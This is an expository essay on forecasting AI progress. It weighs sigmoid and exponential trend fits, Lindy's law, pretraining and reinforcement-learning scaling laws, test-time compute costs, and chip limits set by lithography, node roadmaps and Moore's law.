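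Step And Wait predicted better than the traditional curves. Exponential growth like that of Moore's law did not hold for all the technologies, even within a single market. Sood and colleagues also found that technologies with long average waits went on to make large steps, so a long flat stretch was a poor sign that a technology had reached its ceiling. A weakness of the comparison is that they had proposed the winning model themselves, although they gave several of its rivals the same explanatory variables. If AI behaves in the same way, a year without much progress or a sudden jump would be weak evidence about K.

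### Forecasts that missed the bend

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects forecasts that predicted a slowdown too early. Year after year, the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* showed the growth of solar power levelling off, but solar deployment kept growing. The United Nations made a similar mistake about countries with falling birth rates. Its projections repeatedly showed the decline slowing from about the date of the projection, but the decline continued at its old pace. The essay puts Ge and colleagues' sigmoid for AI at the top of the same list.

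Birth rates can't fall below zero, so the UN was right that the decline had to flatten. The essay says that this may have happened in South Korea last year, while rates in Colombia and Chile are still falling. These examples show that a forecaster can be right about the shape of a curve and wrong about the date for many years running. They do not show that this is the usual mistake, because the essay selected them to make the point. Experts have erred in the other direction too. For several decades, forecasts of what nuclear power would cost in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three, according to Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*

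Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how far one can trust a trend without knowing anything about the technology behind it. They took yearly costs for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, put themselves at each date in the past, and predicted later costs from the trend of the preceding five years. This gave them about 6,400 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year's change is a constant trend plus a random shock, and the shocks add up. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error, measured in units of the yearly noise, is

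(m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks, and the term τ²/m, which becomes the larger of the two at long range, comes from error in the estimated slope. With m = 5, the typical forecast error ten years ahead is five times the typical error one year ahead.

Farmer and Lafond conclude that trends sometimes break, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. Their main example is solar modules, which cost $256 per watt of capacity in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. That is a fall by a factor of about 2,330 after inflation, and since 1980 the price has dropped about 10% a year. This decline was a reason to doubt that deployment was about to level off.

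Their conclusion is somewhat too favourable to trends. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose costs rose. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies would fail that test. The study is also limited to costs, and a technology can keep getting cheaper after its performance stops improving.

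### What epidemics show about turning points

Epidemics are the textbook case of S-shaped growth, and researchers understand how they spread much better than they understand what drives AI. Even so, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, found that nobody can calculate the turning point with certainty before it arrives. In their model of COVID-19 in Spain, healthy people enter lockdown at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. Each infected person at first infects R₀ others. Lockdown gradually lowers that number to

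R₀ · p/(p + q)

If the result is below 1, the epidemic peaks and shrinks. If it is above 1, the epidemic returns to exponential growth at a lower rate and stops only when it runs short of people to infect. The curve of cases bends downwards either way, so the bend alone is not enough to tell which is happening.

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, when the curve was already bending, and estimated a 26% chance that the epidemic would peak under the existing measures and a 74% chance that it would merely slow down. It peaked around 18 April, but Spain had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, which changed the conditions, so the forecast was not quite wrong. Better data would not have removed the uncertainty. When Castro and colleagues generated error-free data from the model itself and fitted only the growth phase, a wide range of futures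 still matched. With data up to 9 May, after the real peak, their estimates of when confirmed cases would fall below 1,000 still spanned about three months.

A slowdown in AI would be similarly ambiguous. If the doubling time of METR's time horizons lengthened from four months to eight, the horizons could be approaching a plateau or still growing exponentially at a slower rate, and the first year or so of data might fit either. Developers would also react, as the Spanish government did, by moving money to methods that still worked.

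Turning points become easier to see once they have passed. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted a flexible S-curve to the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, in Toronto. The method could detect the outbreak's three turning points 5 to 10 days after they occurred. One of them marked the start of a second wave after the first had levelled off, so the epidemic followed two S-curves in succession. The second wave turned on 24 May. Its estimated ceiling was 223 cases with data up to the next day, 271 four days later, and about 249 from early June onwards.

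Forecasters can sometimes predict when something will happen but not how large it will be. Drake (2005), in *Fundamental Limits to the Precision of Early Warning Systems for Epidemics*, cites research on meningitis in which the Harmattan, a seasonal wind, helped predict when epidemics would come but not how many people would fall ill. He suspects that for diseases that spread from person to person, the final number of cases can't be predicted precisely, however good the information.

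### Lindy's law and the 22%

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander uses Lindy's law to estimate a 22% chance that AI's current trend breaks within two years. He justifies the rule with the example of a geyser. A geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago is quite likely to erupt within the next hour, but one that last erupted 100,000 years ago is very unlikely to, because a visitor would have had to arrive at the very end of an enormous wait.

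The argument assumes that the visitor arrives at a random point in the wait, so the fraction u of a trend's whole life that has already passed is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If the trend has lasted t years, its total life is t/u. It will last more than T further years only if u is less than t/(t + T), which has probability t/(t + T). The chance that it ends within T years is therefore T/(t + T). For the second geyser this is 60/70, or 86%. For AI, where the trend has lasted seven years, the chance that it ends within the next two is 2/9, or 22%.

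Much depends on the starting date. Alexander counts from 2019, usually taken as the start of the era in which developers improved models mainly by making them larger. One could also count from 2012, when a deep neural network won a major image-recognition contest, or from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning model.

| Trend counted from | Age in May 2026 | Median remaining life | Chance of ending within two years |
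|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 years | 14 years | 12.5% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 7 years | 22% |
| September 2024 | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 54% |

Alexander says time should be counted from the last change in the trend's shape. Moss found a kink in METR's data around 2024, and if that kink is real, the bottom row applies under the rule as Alexander states it. But a change of shape can also be an acceleration, so neither the 22% nor the 54% is the probability of a slowdown.

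The seven years is a median, although the essay also calls it an average. The mean under this distribution is infinite, because the chance of survival falls so slowly that very long lifetimes keep adding to the average without limit. A trend that is seven years old has a 10% chance of lasting another 63 years and a 1% chance of lasting another 693. It also has a 10% chance of ending within about nine months. A range of nine months to 63 years reflects how little is known, but few people could plan with it.

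Forecasters who use the rule can still be surprised. In July 1976 the airspeed record had been climbing for almost 70 years. Lindy's law would have given about a 3% chance that the climb would end within two years, but it ended immediately. A single case can't refute a probability, especially a case that people remember because the climb ended.

### Counting the inputs instead

The obvious objection to relying on Lindy's law is that analysts can measure the chips, data centres, spending and training data that go into AI, and can estimate how fast each will grow. Alexander agrees that understanding the process is the best way to forecast it. He asks anyone who predicts an early plateau either to present a model of AI progress or to explain why Lindy's law should not be the default. In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, a blog post on fitting such curves to early data, Crozier likewise concludes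 that a forecaster probably needs knowledge of the system beyond the data, such as a physical reason for the growth rate or an independent estimate of the final level.

Knowing what drives a trend helps some forecasts more than others. Wright's law, a simple causal idea, says that costs fall as cumulative production rises. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared it with plain extrapolation over time and found that in the vast majority of cases the two forecasts erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. Alexander says one can forecast epidemics from the rate of spread, the chance of recovery and the number of people at risk, which is more optimistic than Castro and colleagues' results support. From the mechanism, they could tell what would decide the outcome in Spain, but not when the epidemic would peak.

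A list of the inputs to AI progress can also support a forecast of early levelling off. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* considers computing power, algorithms, data, scientific experiments and the predictability of the world, and argues that a binding limit on any one of them is enough to end exponential growth. Its example for algorithms is sorting a list, where the largest gains came between 1956 and 1959 and later ones were small. Readers replied that humans learn from far less data than AI systems do, so much better learning algorithms must be possible. The author conceded that algorithms were the weakest part of the case, but held that new knowledge would still have to come from slow experiments in the real world.

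The dispute is over whether the list of limits is complete and whether developers can substitute one input for another. Alexander notes that researchers keep finding new ways to generate training data when supplies run short, and that nobody knows how long they can continue. He says the forecasters who have modelled these inputs in detail expect developers to keep scaling up at the present rate for another few years, but are unsure whether AI that helps build better AI would then speed up the scaling.

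## Training experiments on what more computing power buys

Training compute is the easiest of these inputs to study by experiment. Researchers can train many models that differ only in size or amount of data, measure each model's performance, and fit a formula called a scaling law to the results. They can then use it to estimate how much extra compute improves a model when the method stays the same.

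### The Chinchilla law

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/5 would have a loss of ln 5, or about 1.6.

The best-known scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, and takes its name from their model Chinchilla. They fitted this formula to more than 400 training runs:

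L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the data grow. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Training takes about 6·N·D arithmetic operations, so we can use the law to calculate how much compute any improvement requires. Halving the size term takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many parameters. Halving the data term takes 2^(1/0.28), or about 12, times as many tokens. Halving the whole excess over E therefore takes roughly 90 times the compute, and no other method takes less if the model already splits its compute optimally between parameters and tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters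 and 1.4 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.94, or 0.25 above E. Ninety times the compute would lower the loss to 1.81, and halving the excess again would bring the total to about 8,300 times the original compute.

This curve is a power law approaching a floor. Unlike a sigmoid, it has no slow start or inflection point. Returns diminish from the first run, and each 90-fold increase in compute halves the remaining excess above the floor. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that pace the excess halves about every three and a quarter years, even without better algorithms. The approach to the floor would slow sharply if compute stopped growing exponentially.

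In later fits, closing a given fraction of the gap between a model's loss and the minimum possible loss took less computing power, and the minimum itself was higher. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the law on C4, a different collection of web text, and researchers at Epoch AI re-estimated the constants from Hoffmann and colleagues' own data in 2024.

| Fit | Floor E | α | β | Compute needed to halve the excess |
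|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 91 times |
| C4 web text, 2023 | 1.87 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 51 times |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 1.82 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 49 times |

The original fit and Epoch AI's give nearly the same total loss for Chinchilla, at 1.94 and 1.97. More compute could lower this loss by at most 0.25 according to the original fit, and by at most 0.16 according to Epoch AI's. As with the early part of a logistic curve, the data determine the present value much more precisely than the limit.

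Recent work has made the law less credible as a forecast, though it is still useful for deciding how to divide a compute budget. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the law predicts large runs from small ones, and found that it predicted poorly, with errors that grew as the gap in compute widened. This casts doubt on using E to predict where pretraining will end up, since that requires extrapolating to unlimited compute.

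The derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best number of training tokens per parameter stays constant as compute grows only if α equals β. Under the original exponents, it nearly doubles with each thousandfold increase in compute, but under Epoch AI's it changes little, which would ease any shortage of training text. Chinchilla's ratio was 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often go far beyond this on purpose, because a small model trained on extra data is cheaper to run.

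### Why the floor is not human level

E measures how unpredictable text is. Many words could follow "She opened the", and no reader could know which one the writer chose. A loss of 1.69 corresponds to choosing among about five equally likely tokens each time. E depends on the text and on how a program splits it into tokens, and it does not measure human ability.

People are worse than even small language models at predicting the next token in a text. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues asked 60 people to guess the next token repeatedly in passages of web text, and showed them the right answer after each guess. The participants got 29% of their 18,530 guesses right. OpenAI's GPT-3, a large model from 2020, scored 56%, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice hardly helped. The seven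 people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%.

The gap shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words. People may have struggled with the awkward way programs split text into tokens, but the filter may also have introduced its own bias. Because a model also gives a probability for every possible token, the researchers ran a second experiment in which people rated the relative likelihood of two candidate tokens. People again did worse than a small model, but this result is weaker because some participants found the scoring confusing and the experiment offered only 11 probabilities to choose from. An earlier estimate had put people ahead of GPT-3, but it was extrapolated far beyond the models tested, using ratings of how human some sentences sounded.

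Models became better than people at next-token prediction while still much worse at most intellectual work. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all of them, including rare names and facts. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that models may also predict better because they store more general knowledge than people, and cautions that a good predictor may still plan badly. Where a model's loss falls between human loss and E is therefore a poor guide to whether the model matches people at other tasks.

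### From smoothly falling loss to an S-shaped score

A steady fall in loss can produce an S-shaped curve in test scores. Suppose a task has n steps, each with one right answer, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the model's average loss per step is ε and mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability e^(−nε). If ε falls as a power of compute, the probability of success plotted against the logarithm of compute is a Gompertz curve, a standard S-shaped curve.

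| Halvings of loss per step | Loss per step | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.005% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.025 | 8% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.0125 | 29% | 0.0004% |
| 4 | 0.00625 | 54% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.0031 | 73% | 4% |
| 7 | 0.0008 | 92% | 46% |

Each time compute grows by the same multiple, the model's error rate per step halves. Despite this steady improvement, its score on the 100-step task stays near zero, climbs steeply and then flattens. It flattens because the test's maximum score is 100%, and by then the model's score on the 1,000-step task is rising fastest.

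Real benchmark scores follow this pattern fairly well. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gathered results for about 7,000 versions of openly available models on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted a sigmoid in the logarithm of pretraining compute to estimate the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given level of compute. At 10²⁴ operations, the fitted score was 83% for following instructions, 54% for hard maths problems and 42% for graduate-level science questions.

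They then used curves fitted to older models to predict newer ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models above the curve was within 2 percentage points of what they expected. The main exception was hard maths, where later models kept beating the boundary at the same compute. The sigmoid shape is partly an assumption, because every curve that varied smoothly with compute had to level off at or below 100%. But the drift in maths did not depend on that assumption, and it shows that a boundary of this kind can move without any increase in pretraining compute.

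### Sigmoids fitted to reinforcement learning

For RL, researchers have fitted sigmoids directly to the course of training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question, a GPU-hour being an hour of work by one AI chip. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems whose answers a computer could check. Every 100 training steps they tested it on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They described the share of correct answers, R, by the formula

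R = R₀ + (K − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of compute, where C is the compute spent on RL, R₀ is the starting score and K is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and b sets how steeply the curve rises.

The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. From the data up to 50,000 hours, the formula predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the score levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same data predicted 100%, or 74% if the fit excluded the first 5,000 hours instead of the first 1,500. With a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 hours predicted the results up to 45,000 hours. Three repetitions of a shorter run gave ceilings within 1.5 percentage points of one another. The fitting procedure allowed only ceilings between 45% and 80%, but these estimates fell well inside that range.

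Those forecasts are good, but they cover a short distance. Doubling or tripling a run is much less than the more than tenfold increase in RL compute that Khatri and colleagues report between OpenAI's o1 and o3. The longest run had also probably passed its midpoint before the forecast began, and that is when data become informative about a ceiling.

Far beyond C_mid, the gap to K shrinks as a power law in compute with exponent b. In the longest training run, b was about 1.7, so each doubling of compute in this range removes about 70% of the remaining gap. Under the original Chinchilla exponents, doubling pretraining compute removes 10% of the excess loss. A fixed RL recipe can therefore achieve most of its possible improvement within a few doublings, while pretraining still has small gains left after many.

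### What moved the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues changed one part of the training recipe at a time to see whether it affected the ceiling, K, or only how quickly training approached it. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Before that change, the software that generated answers and the software that learned from them computed slightly different probabilities, and RL is very sensitive to such mismatches. The choice of loss function, which determines how the model learns from its scores, also affected the ceiling.

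Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final score. Larger batches of problems had the same effect, so a recipe that looked worse in a short experiment could score higher in a long one. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller model's results with a sixth of the RL compute. Other choices, such as how the method normalised scores and kept the chips busy, mainly affected the speed of progress.

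Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe, then reversed them one by one in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most variants reached nearly the same ceiling, so the effects of the individual choices did not simply add up. Even reversing the arithmetic fix made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model. This may be why *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) counts numerical precision and loss design among the choices that change efficiency. It lists the training data, the quality of the answer checker, the length of the context and the model's architecture among the things that can move the ceiling.

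The jump from 52% to 61% shows that a fitted ceiling may not be a limit on what a model can learn. The first curve flattened smoothly, and nothing in its shape indicated that a numerical mismatch was holding it down. *Predictable GRPO* (2026), a mathematical model of a common RL method, treats the plateau as the point where the training process comes to rest. This explains why a given process stops improving but does not rule out that a different process would come to rest at a higher point.

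### Later tests of the RL curves

Two studies from 2026 make early estimates of K look less dependable. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model twice, once on maths alone and once on maths and programming. They fitted both a sigmoid and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps of each run, and the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. When they continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the maths-only run followed the straight line more closely, while the mixed run bent towards a plateau, as expected from the sigmoid.

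Cheng and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of training, that both formulas closely approximate the same curve over a limited range, so a good fit is not evidence that a plateau is near. Forecasts held up well on maths tests and on the average score, but were less reliable for programming and planning. In their earlier test, Khatri and colleagues used problems of the same kind as those in the training set, which made prediction easier.

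A second team, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), used chess to experiment more cheaply. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, they pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and then used RL on chess puzzles. They concluded that researchers can't reliably identify an RL ceiling until a run is long enough to level off. Most of their runs were too short, so they fitted a straight line in the logarithm of compute instead.

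The level of that line depended strongly on pretraining. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99. Models that had seen more data also improved faster during RL. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on maths showed the same pattern. If this holds for the largest models, further pretraining would raise the returns to RL, and a plateau in one RL run would be weak evidence about the next generation. The best split of the budget between pretraining and RL also changed with scale. In a projection from the fitted law, RL's share rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size for RL also grows as a power of training compute.

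Researchers still disagree about whether RL teaches new skills or only makes a model use existing ones more often. On easy puzzles, Shen and colleagues found that RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted correct moves whose initial probability was below 5%, but it also reinforced wrong moves. The trained models still struggled with lines longer than five moves. Because both effects occur, neither view gives a general rule for where RL's ceiling lies.

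### Extra computation at answering time

Developers can also spend compute after training, by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. Repeated attempts are the simpler case to analyse. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, it solves it at least once in N attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

Cheng and colleagues measured this on a task called BoxNet. Before RL, their model succeeded in 3.8% of single attempts and solved 34% of the problems when given 1,024 attempts at each. If every problem had been equally hard, that many attempts would have solved practically all of them. For most of the unsolved problems, the chance of success per attempt must have been about one in a thousand or less, so more attempts of the same kind would have helped only slowly.

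RL raised the single-attempt score to 9.9% and the score with 1,024 attempts to 51%. On several maths tests, however, it improved the first attempt but lowered the total number of problems solved in 1,024 attempts. Repeated attempts help little unless a person or a computer can recognise the correct answer.

### Ord's argument about cost

Toby Ord argued in a series of 2025 essays that gains from both RL and answering-time compute require large increases in compute. He used charts OpenAI published with o1, in which the model's score on a mathematics competition rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The line for RL was about half as steep as the line for answering time. A hundredfold increase in answering-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, so the same improvement from RL would need about a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

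Part of his explanation is that RL gets little information per unit of compute. In pretraining, a model learns something from every token. In the RL runs of Khatri and colleagues, the model could write about 14,000 tokens before it was marked right or wrong, and that mark carries at most one bit of information.

Ord also thinks that scaling up RL seemed to add little to total training compute mainly because developers started from a low base. Khatri and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on RL for its R1-Zero model, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. If pretraining is held constant, a tenfold increase in RL compute from that level raises total training compute by about a third. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by about 3.5, and the one after that by about 8. Answering-time compute has a different drawback, since users must pay for it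 again with every question.

However, the o1 charts describe one early recipe and one test, and the slope varies. Shen and colleagues found steeper RL gains in models with more pretraining, and Khatri and colleagues found large differences between recipes. The competition score also cannot exceed 100%, so the line had to bend soon after 80%.

Falling prices offset some of the expense. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 each year since 2023. At those rates, an answer that costs a hundred times too much becomes affordable in about two to three years. Developers may also recover part of the cost by training the next model on the results of long reasoning, so that it needs less computation for the same problem. Both effects lower the price of a level of performance that someone has already reached. Developers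 still need ever larger multiples of compute to exceed that level by the same methods, so Ord's argument is a better reason to expect a slowdown than a plateau.

### Methods outside the experiments

A scaling law describes the methods researchers used in the training runs it was fitted to. The Chinchilla law of 2022 has no term for the reinforcement learning that later taught models to reason. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 to 6 a year, mostly through many small changes. Researchers could have measured the effect of each change once it existed, but a curve fitted earlier would not have included that effect.

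Results on the hard maths problems studied by Zhang and colleagues show how large the omission can be. In their statistical model, the boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest releases in the data, from 2022, and the latest, from 2026. On a test that relies more on stored knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of the gain in maths may reflect training on very similar problems, and the later models were trained on more data. Even so, an experiment with the methods of 2022 would have put the ceiling for models of that size far too low. Zhang and colleagues note that a new kind of recipe could raise their boundaries again at the same compute, in which case newer models would exceed the fitted curve more often than expected.

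## Chip limits from lithography, Moore's law and energy

With known methods, each further improvement in a model takes a large multiple of the compute already used. How much more compute developers can afford depends partly on chips, which have been getting cheaper and more efficient for about sixty years, mainly because manufacturers kept making transistors smaller. Nobody can calculate a ceiling for AI capability from first principles, but engineers can use known physics to estimate some of the limits on chips.

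### How light sets the smallest feature

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced printing machines, gives the size of the smallest feature as

CD = k₁·λ/NA

CD is the critical dimension, which for a row of parallel lines is the half-pitch, or half the distance from one line to the next. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics collect. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process. Engineers can lower k₁, but not below 0.25. One way is to control how light strikes the mask that carries the pattern, as ASML's *Pushing k1 further* explains.

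EUV lithography uses extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm), which gives these half-pitches for a single exposure:

| Numerical aperture | k₁ = 0.3 | k₁ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 (standard EUV machine) | 12.3 nm | 10.2 nm |
| 0.55 (High-NA machine) | 7.4 nm | 6.1 nm |
| 0.75 (a possible successor) | 5.4 nm | 4.5 nm |
| 1 (the most a vacuum allows) | 4.1 nm | 3.4 nm |

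A line 3.4 nm wide would span only six or seven repeating units of the silicon crystal. Chipmakers can print lines finer than the limits in the table by splitting a pattern between two or more exposures, but each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error.

A shorter wavelength would reduce every number in the table in proportion. The move from 193 nm light to EUV shortened the wavelength 14-fold. ASML says such a change brings the largest gains but requires new machines, light sources, materials and processes. IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* shows how much work the move to EUV took. A laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, first flattening each droplet into a disk and then vaporising it into a plasma that emits the light. Because every gas absorbs EUV, the light must travel to the wafer through a near-vacuum.

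### What node names measure

Manufacturers name each generation of process, or node, after a length. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, calls its current node N2, for 2 nm. Its later nodes are A16 and A14, for 16 and 14 ångströms (1.6 and 1.4 nm). These lengths do not match the spacing of anything on the chip. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a "3 nm" process a gate pitch, the distance from one transistor's gate to the next, of 48 nm.

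They also cite the industry's 2022 roadmap, which projected that the gate pitch would shrink only to 38 nm by 2037. If the other dimension of each transistor shrank proportionally, 1.6 times as many transistors would fit on a given area. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would give about 180 times as many over those 15 years.

Optics alone can't explain such slow progress, because a pitch of 48 nm is a half-pitch of 24 nm, about twice the smallest that a standard EUV machine can print in one exposure. Resolution matters more for the finest wires, which are closer together than the gates. Transistors also need room for electrical contacts, and they leak current when their gates are too short. Ho and colleagues estimate from more basic physics that transistors could eventually be between 2.5 and 15 nm wide, so the roadmap stops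 well short of the physical limit.

TSMC's N2 node was already in production when the company set out its plans in April 2026, and A16 will be its first node to deliver power through the back of the wafer, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Tech Symposium 2026 By The Numbers* (2026). Delivering power this way frees space on the front for signal wires. TSMC (2026) plans A12, an enhancement of A14 that also delivers power through the back, for 2029.

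| Start of production | Node | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | N2 | first generation of nanosheet transistors |
| 2027 | A16 | power through the back of the wafer |
| 2028 | A14 | second generation of nanosheet transistors |
| 2028 | N2U | 3–4% more speed or 8–10% less power |
| 2029 | A13 | 6% less area than A14 |
| 2029 | A12 | A14 with power through the back |

The figures for N2U's and A13's gains come from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC unveils A13 process at North American forum*. Both nodes refine an existing process, so their gains are smaller than a full generation's. Bits&Chips' *TSMC maps dual track roadmap to 2029 with A12 A13 and N2U* reports that TSMC plans a new node for high-performance chips every two years. This matches the classic interval of Moore's law, but a new node name no longer implies twice as many transistors.

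TSMC's plans include no High-NA machines for any node through 2029, and its A16 node has slipped to 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). Intel has been keener on High-NA and took delivery of the first machine. TSMC's choice suggests that older machines can still meet its needs, at least through 2029, and that High-NA's finer printing is not yet worth the price.

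Chipmakers could also increase density without printing finer lines by stacking one transistor directly on top of another. Intel, TSMC and imec, a Belgian research institute, have built laboratory versions. Two layers can at most double the number of transistors in a given area, which is one generation of Moore's law. Heat from both layers must also escape through the same surface.

### EUV machines and the number of chips

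ASML is the only commercial maker of EUV machines, so its output limits how many advanced chips the world can produce, however good each chip is. The limit also depends on how fast each machine works and how many EUV exposures each wafer needs.

Suppose, in round numbers, that a lithography machine makes 150 exposures an hour for 7,000 hours a year, and that a finished wafer needs 20 exposures. The machine can then support about 52,000 wafers a year. A standard wafer holds about 60 chips as large as Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, so one machine could support about 3 million such chips a year before losses to defects. If a chipmaker adds five exposures per wafer to print finer patterns, each machine supports a fifth fewer chips.

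ASML's lithography machines last for many years, so if ASML built the same number every year, the installed stock and chip production would keep growing, but only linearly. For chip production to keep growing exponentially, ASML's output would have to grow exponentially too. Chipmakers can increase AI chip production faster than total chip production for a while by shifting wafers from phones and computers to AI, but only until AI takes most of the wafers.

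### Four trends under one name

People often use "Moore's law" for four different trends, in transistor density, clock speed, energy per operation and performance per dollar. These trends have not slowed at the same time.

Clock speed stalled first, in the mid-2000s. The energy a transistor uses each time it switches rises with the square of the voltage, and for decades every new generation of chips ran at a lower voltage, so designers could raise clock speeds without overheating the chip. Then voltages approached the level at which transistors leak too much current, and they have fallen little since. Ho and colleagues put them at about 0.7 volts. The H100 runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, slower than many desktop processors of 2005, but it performs about 540,000 arithmetic operations on 16-bit numbers in parallel in every cycle.

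Computers' energy efficiency has kept improving, but more slowly. Koomey's law is the observation that the number of operations a computer performs per joule doubles at regular intervals. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000 and 2.7 years since then. Over a decade, the earlier pace multiplies efficiency by about 100 and the later one by 13. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the trend is now flattening further as chips approach a floor of around 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation. That floor can't apply at every numerical precision, because the newest AI chips already use less than half that energy per 4-bit operation at peak performance.

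Performance per dollar matters most to someone paying for a training run, but it is the hardest measure to establish. Genewein and colleagues report that it has grown steadily for six decades, by a factor of about 1.5 a year. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, says that for GPUs, the chips that train most AI models, it peaked around 2018, apart from gains from a few features that manufacturers could add only once. A recent stall could easily go unnoticed in a sixty-year average. Performance per dollar also depends on the seller's profit. An H100 GPU sold for about $30,000 in 2023, which Ho and colleagues say was far more than it cost to make, so competition could lower the price of compute substantially even if chips did not improve.

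### How much of the recent gain can happen only once

Comparing the H100 with Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 design, shows how manufacturers have increased performance while transistors shrank slowly. SemiAnalysis' *Jensen Math Changes Every Year* gives Rubin's announced speed, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives its energy efficiency. Rubin's power figure is the speed divided by the efficiency.

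| | H100 | Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large compute dies per package | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bits per number | 16 | 4 | |
| Peak operations per second | 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 50 |
| Peak operations per joule | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 18 |
| Power | 700 W | about 2,000 W | 2.9 |

Most of the 50-fold increase in speed comes from changes that can't continue for long. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a lithography machine can print only a limited area in one exposure. Rubin's designers therefore put two maximum-size dies side by side. This doubles the speed of the package, but it also doubles the silicon and uses more power, so it does little to lower the cost of each operation.

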